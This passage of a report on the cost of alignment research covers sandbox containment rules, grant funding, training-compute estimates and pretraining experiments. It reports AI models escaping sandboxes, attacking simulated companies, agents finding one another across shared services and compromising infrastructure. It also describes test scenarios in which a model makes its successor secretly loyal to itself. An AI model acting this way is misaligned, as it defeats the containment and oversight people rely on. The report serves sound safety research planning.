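In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Those audits presumably included Petri. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, but it expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

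### Can small groups meet the new requirements?

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox, connected by default only to the model, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
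- Confirm that every task has a solution.
- Tell the model what is off limits, as an instruction rather than a claim about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Most of these measures are sensible and some cost almost nothing, but together they could cost a small group far more than the test itself. If the group wants 1,000 two-hour runs and does 20 at a time, they will take 100 hours. It can schedule those hours for when somebody is present, so it does not need staff on call all night.

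| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 × $2 | $2,000 |
| Building and testing the sandbox | One engineer for three months | $50,000 |
| Supervision | 100 hours × $100 | $10,000 |
| Live monitor | 1,000 × $10 | $10,000 |

Containment and monitoring cost $70,000, or 35 times as much as the runs. A second study could reuse the sandbox and would need about $20,000 for supervision and monitoring. Runs that last for days would cost much more, because somebody would have to be available overnight.

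Most small groups study public models with their safeguards on, and these requirements do not apply to those tests. The requirements could still shut small groups out of the work that matters most before a release, unless the groups find a cheaper way to do it.

One option is a simulated environment, in which a second model generates every tool's replies and the tested model cannot reach any real system. Anthropic used this method to study a model it had deliberately trained on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, without risk to anyone. Simulation also suits tests with no honest solution, which the rule about solvable tasks would otherwise discourage. Its weakness is that a loophole appears only if the simulator generates it, and it seems very unlikely that anyone would have scripted 1,200 agents finding one another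 through a package service.

Testing weaker or better-protected models is also safer, but it makes the behaviour rarer. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions used in its products cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. At $2 a run, measuring a behaviour to the same relative precision costs $950 if it occurs in 5% of runs and about $100,000 if it occurs in 0.05%. The result would also describe the protected product, and may be weak evidence about the underlying model.

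A shared secure facility would let small groups test the dangerous version. Assuming it cost $2 million a year, half of it for on-call staff, 20 groups could each pay $100,000. That is more than the first study in the table costs, so the facility would make sense mainly for groups that run several studies a year or need runs lasting days. The operator would have to keep the groups' sandboxes completely separate, because OpenAI's agents found one another through a service their sandboxes shared.

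## Grants and public computers for universities and non-profits

Most universities and non-profits cannot pay for a secure testing facility, or for training their own models, out of ordinary income. They depend on grants and access to other organisations' computers. The UK AI Security Institute leads an international fund, the Alignment Project, that offers both.

### The Alignment Project

The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. New backers added £12 million in early 2026, bringing the total to £27 million (about $36 million). The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. The funded projects come from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

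An applicant therefore had at most a 7.5% chance of success at the outset, but a 59% chance once shortlisted. If a first application took two days and a full one took two weeks, the applicants together spent about ten years of unpaid work on applying, worth $2 million at the $200,000 salary assumed earlier. The wait for a decision was fairly short, at eight to ten weeks after the first deadline according to the timetable in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

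The Alignment Project is a large fund for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. However, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder that also backs the Alignment Project, has £59 million for a single programme.

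### What a grant pays for

An even split of the money would have given each project £450,000, or about $600,000. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), or up to £83,000 a project.

These averages say little about what a particular group gets. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and if 20 projects had received the maximum, the other 40 would have averaged £175,000. The credits may also be part of the £27 million, in which case the average in cash is only £367,000. And projects differ enormously in how much computing they need, as three of the funded ones illustrate:

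- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Most of this is theory, which needs researchers' time and hardly any computing.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. They have to train models repeatedly, and their plan includes tests at a meaningful scale.
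- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Building such a system could absorb far more computing than the average share of credits. Bengio also advises the fund, although expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.

Most funded projects should last 6 to 24 months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Grants cover salaries and access to computers, but not equipment intended mainly for use after the project ends, so a university cannot use one to build up its own cluster. A grant can fund a doctoral student only for the length of the project. At the £150,000 a year per person assumed earlier for the institute's own staff, £450,000 would employ three people for one year and leave nothing for computing.

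A university that wants a permanent testing programme would need repeated grants, which the fund has not reliably offered. The UK AI Security Institute announced that a second round would open in summer 2026, and its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

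Other grants are mostly of similar size or smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 a project and decided on computing case by case, according to the institute's *Grants*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, an average of about $455,000 each. One of them, Apollo Research, was funded to work on monitors that detect scheming.

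### Developers among the funders

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI back the Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and would fund 12 projects of average size.

Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argues in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that no single organisation will solve the hardest problems and that independent teams need to test different assumptions. OpenAI has also said its contribution does not influence which projects the fund chooses, according to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. On this view, the companies are only adding to the research that governments and charities would fund alone.

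One argument against taking the money is that researchers who will need another grant in two years may avoid a project that could embarrass a backer, even if no company interferes. Restrictions on publication are a more specific concern. The institute told applicants in 2025 that it would settle any restrictions case by case, depending partly on the source of the funding, and that the funding agreement is usually not negotiable. Someone planning to publish unflattering results about a backer's model should ask about restrictions before signing.

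A pooled fund is still better than a direct gift from a developer, such as the model credits OpenAI and Google gave the Princeton leaderboard, because the institute oversees the selection and no recipient depends on one company. But if OpenAI did not contribute to a future round of the same size, the institute would have to find a fifth of the money elsewhere.

### The cost of training a model from scratch

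Most alignment research starts from a finished model. But to find out whether something in the training data causes a behaviour, researchers may have to train two models that differ only in their data. A standard approximation gives the amount of computing this takes:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

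Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations. An H100 chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 14,600 hours, which costs $36,500 at $2.50 an hour. Comparing four mixtures of training data, with three models trained on each, takes twelve such runs and costs about $440,000. An average grant from the Alignment Project would then have $160,000 left, which is less than one researcher's salary for a year.

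Because the formula multiplies model size by data, a model ten times larger with ten times as much data costs a hundred times more:

| Parameters | Training tokens | H100-hours | Cost of one model | Cost of twelve | Time for one model on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 50 billion | 146 | $365 | $4,400 | 18 hours |
| 7 billion | 500 billion | 14,600 | $36,500 | $440,000 | 76 days |
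| 70 billion | 5 trillion | 1.46 million | $3.65 million | $44 million | 21 years |

A university can easily afford the experiment in the top row, but the experiment in the bottom row would cost more than the Alignment Project's entire budget.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

One such study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), removed text about biology that could help somebody make a weapon from the training data, then tested the resulting models for that knowledge. The ten authors worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK institute. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in a final stage with higher-quality data.

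Two filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms to find suspect documents. The stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. The milder one passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which selected the ones to keep.

The unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34% on multiple-choice questions that models could not answer by spotting patterns in the options. Guessing would give 25%. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, over ten times more than earlier safeguards withstood. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

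The measured cost is close to the formula's estimate. One run took 15,632 H100-hours, or about five days on 128 chips, and would cost $39,000 at $2.50 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues counted 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. Their chips also completed more operations per second than the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed above, and the two differences cancel almost exactly. Using 8.32 in the formula without also raising the speed would overestimate the cost by 39%.

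The whole project cost far more than one run. The released models came from four main training runs and up to eight of the shorter final stages, equal to about 4.4 full runs. These would cost $170,000, just over a third of the team's $476,000 computing contract. The rest presumably went on trial runs, failed runs, idle chips or a higher hourly price. A group that budgets only for the models it plans to publish may therefore run out of money long before it finishes.

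Filtering added less than 1% to the number of operations but occupied 80 chips for a day and a half. A group that rents chips by the hour would also have to pay for those 2,880 chip-hours, which equal 18% of a training run. The test questions and the documents behind the filter came from an earlier project that had spent over $200,000 making its datasets, about five times the cost of one run. O'Brien and colleagues got this material free because its creators had shared it.

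The study is about what a model knows, so it is research on misuse more than on alignment. Its authors suspected that filtering would work less well on tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up without precise facts.

### Stories about good and bad AI

A follow-up, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models behave worse because they were trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Most of the six authors worked at universities or at Geodesic Research, a small non-profit group in Cambridge. One author, O'Brien, had led the training for *Deep Ignorance*.

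They compared four mixtures of training data, again training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One mixture was ordinary web text, and another had most discussion of AI removed. The other two included invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one mixture and well in the other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

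| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which fits the earlier suspicion about filtering and tendencies. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, so the models had not just memorised answers.

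The harm from bad examples is much less certain. It amounts to six percentage points on one set of questions and nothing on the other. Tice and colleagues could not afford to train any mixture more than once, so their error bars show how much the score changes with the wording of the prompt, but not how much it would change if they trained the same model again.

If identically trained models typically differ from their average by three points, the difference between two single models has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. With three models for each mixture, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the same gap would probably be real. Training the four extra models would cost $140,000 at the paper's estimate of $35,000 each. Repeats are hardly necessary to confirm the drop from 45% to 9%, unless training varies far more than expected. But they would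 help show whether the fall of two to four points in average scores on seven ability tests was a side effect of the good examples or chance.

The researchers then put all the models through the same later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on stories of badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the same kind of stories only near the end of the main training, the final model did worse than the ordinary one, at over 42%.

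The study also tested some public models, including OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI. With the same instruction, and without any of the invented stories, it chose the misaligned action 8% of the time. The comparison is not controlled, because OLMo 2 differs in many other ways, but it suggests that thorough ordinary training could achieve much of the same improvement on this test.

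### A cheaper version of the experiment

Researchers can avoid most of the cost by changing only the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues took a model trained on ordinary text and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from stories about well-behaved AI. After the later training stages, and with no special instruction, this model made the misaligned choice 15% of the time, compared with 13% for a model trained on such stories throughout pretraining and 35% for one trained only on ordinary text.

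The formula gives about 29 H100-hours, or $73, for the extra billion tokens. The later training stages bring the total to roughly $500 per model. Twelve models would cost $6,000 instead of $440,000, so a group with very little money could afford the repeats that the original study lacked. Generating the text would also be cheap, at $200 for half a billion tokens, based on the $0.40 per million tokens that Google charged for output from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

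The saving depends on somebody else having trained and released a suitable model. Tice and colleagues benefited from this, since their ordinary model started from one released with *Deep Ignorance*. At their own price, they needed about $140,000 of computing for four new full-length runs, including one that combined filtering with good examples. If the six authors had each worked on the study for three months at $200,000 a year, their time would have cost $300,000, more than twice as much as the computing.

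The repeats of the final training stages also start from the same model. They show how much those stages vary, but not whether the result would hold for a model with different early training.

### Finding enough computing

Geodesic ran its experiments on 256 chips in Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol that serves university researchers. The $35,000 per model is what the computing time would have cost at $1.75 an hour. The paper credits the computing centre and two other supporters with making the work possible. The *Deep Ignorance* team trained its models under the paid contract, developed its filters on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave had donated to EleutherAI, and used Isambard to test the models against attacks.

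In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024 to share computers with academic researchers. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has also given safety researchers free use of its own cluster. For a training study, the number of chips a group can use at once matters as well as the total hours. A run of 20,000 chip-hours takes just over three days on 256 chips, but 104 days on a server with eight. If a group finds a mistake in its data at the end of the longer run, it may not have enough time left on its grant to start again.

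Renting from a commercial cloud avoids the queue but can cause a cash-flow problem. Twelve 7-billion-parameter models would take 128 rented H100s about eight weeks and cost around $230,000 a month. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, so the university or non-profit would have to cover each month's bill before the grant money arrived. A large university can probably do that, but a non-profit with a few staff may not be able to.

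Cloud credits solve this problem, but if AWS charged $2.50 an hour, the average share of £83,000 would pay for only three of the twelve models. The institute lets applicants ask for more, including dedicated hardware when security requires it, as long as the request is proportionate to the project.

Developers also support individual researchers through fellowships, such as Anthropic's Fellows programme. These can give a researcher temporary access to computing and experienced colleagues, but they do not provide a university with permanent staff who can maintain scaffolds and rerun tests when a new model appears.

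### How much computing does useful alignment work need?

Much alignment research needs little computing. The Alignment Project's grants fund work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Among the experiments described earlier, a default Petri audit costs a few hundred dollars, and a 48-hour search by five of Anthropic's automated researchers costs about $1,200 before scoring and monitoring.

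Small models are also a good choice for studying what causes a behaviour, because a group can train several that differ only in their data. Showing the cause is nearly impossible with a finished commercial model. Other researchers can then examine the released small models to see what changed inside them.

However, small models cannot do many of the things that worry alignment researchers most. Tice and colleagues say that their models could not use tools, reason over long documents or work as agents, so the team could not test them for sabotage or for pretending to be aligned during training. The models were weak even for their size. The ordinary model solved 35% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 86% for OLMo 3 7B.

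Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. As Petrova and Burden observe, a model can call lying wrong and still lie. A score of 9% shows that the model usually picks the option that is good behaviour for an AI assistant, but not what it would do with a password and several hours to work.

Anthropic's two studies with automated researchers gave mixed evidence on whether results carry over to larger models. A group that finds an effect in a 7-billion-parameter model therefore has to check it on a larger model before recommending it to a developer.

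Late training makes such a check affordable. Training a public 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens would take about 290 H100-hours and cost $730, compared with $3.65 million to train one from scratch. The model would need several chips to fit in memory, and a billion tokens might affect it less than they would a small model. If they had too little effect, ten billion tokens would cost $7,300. The group could then run Petri audits to see how the trained model acts when it has tools and a reason to misbehave.
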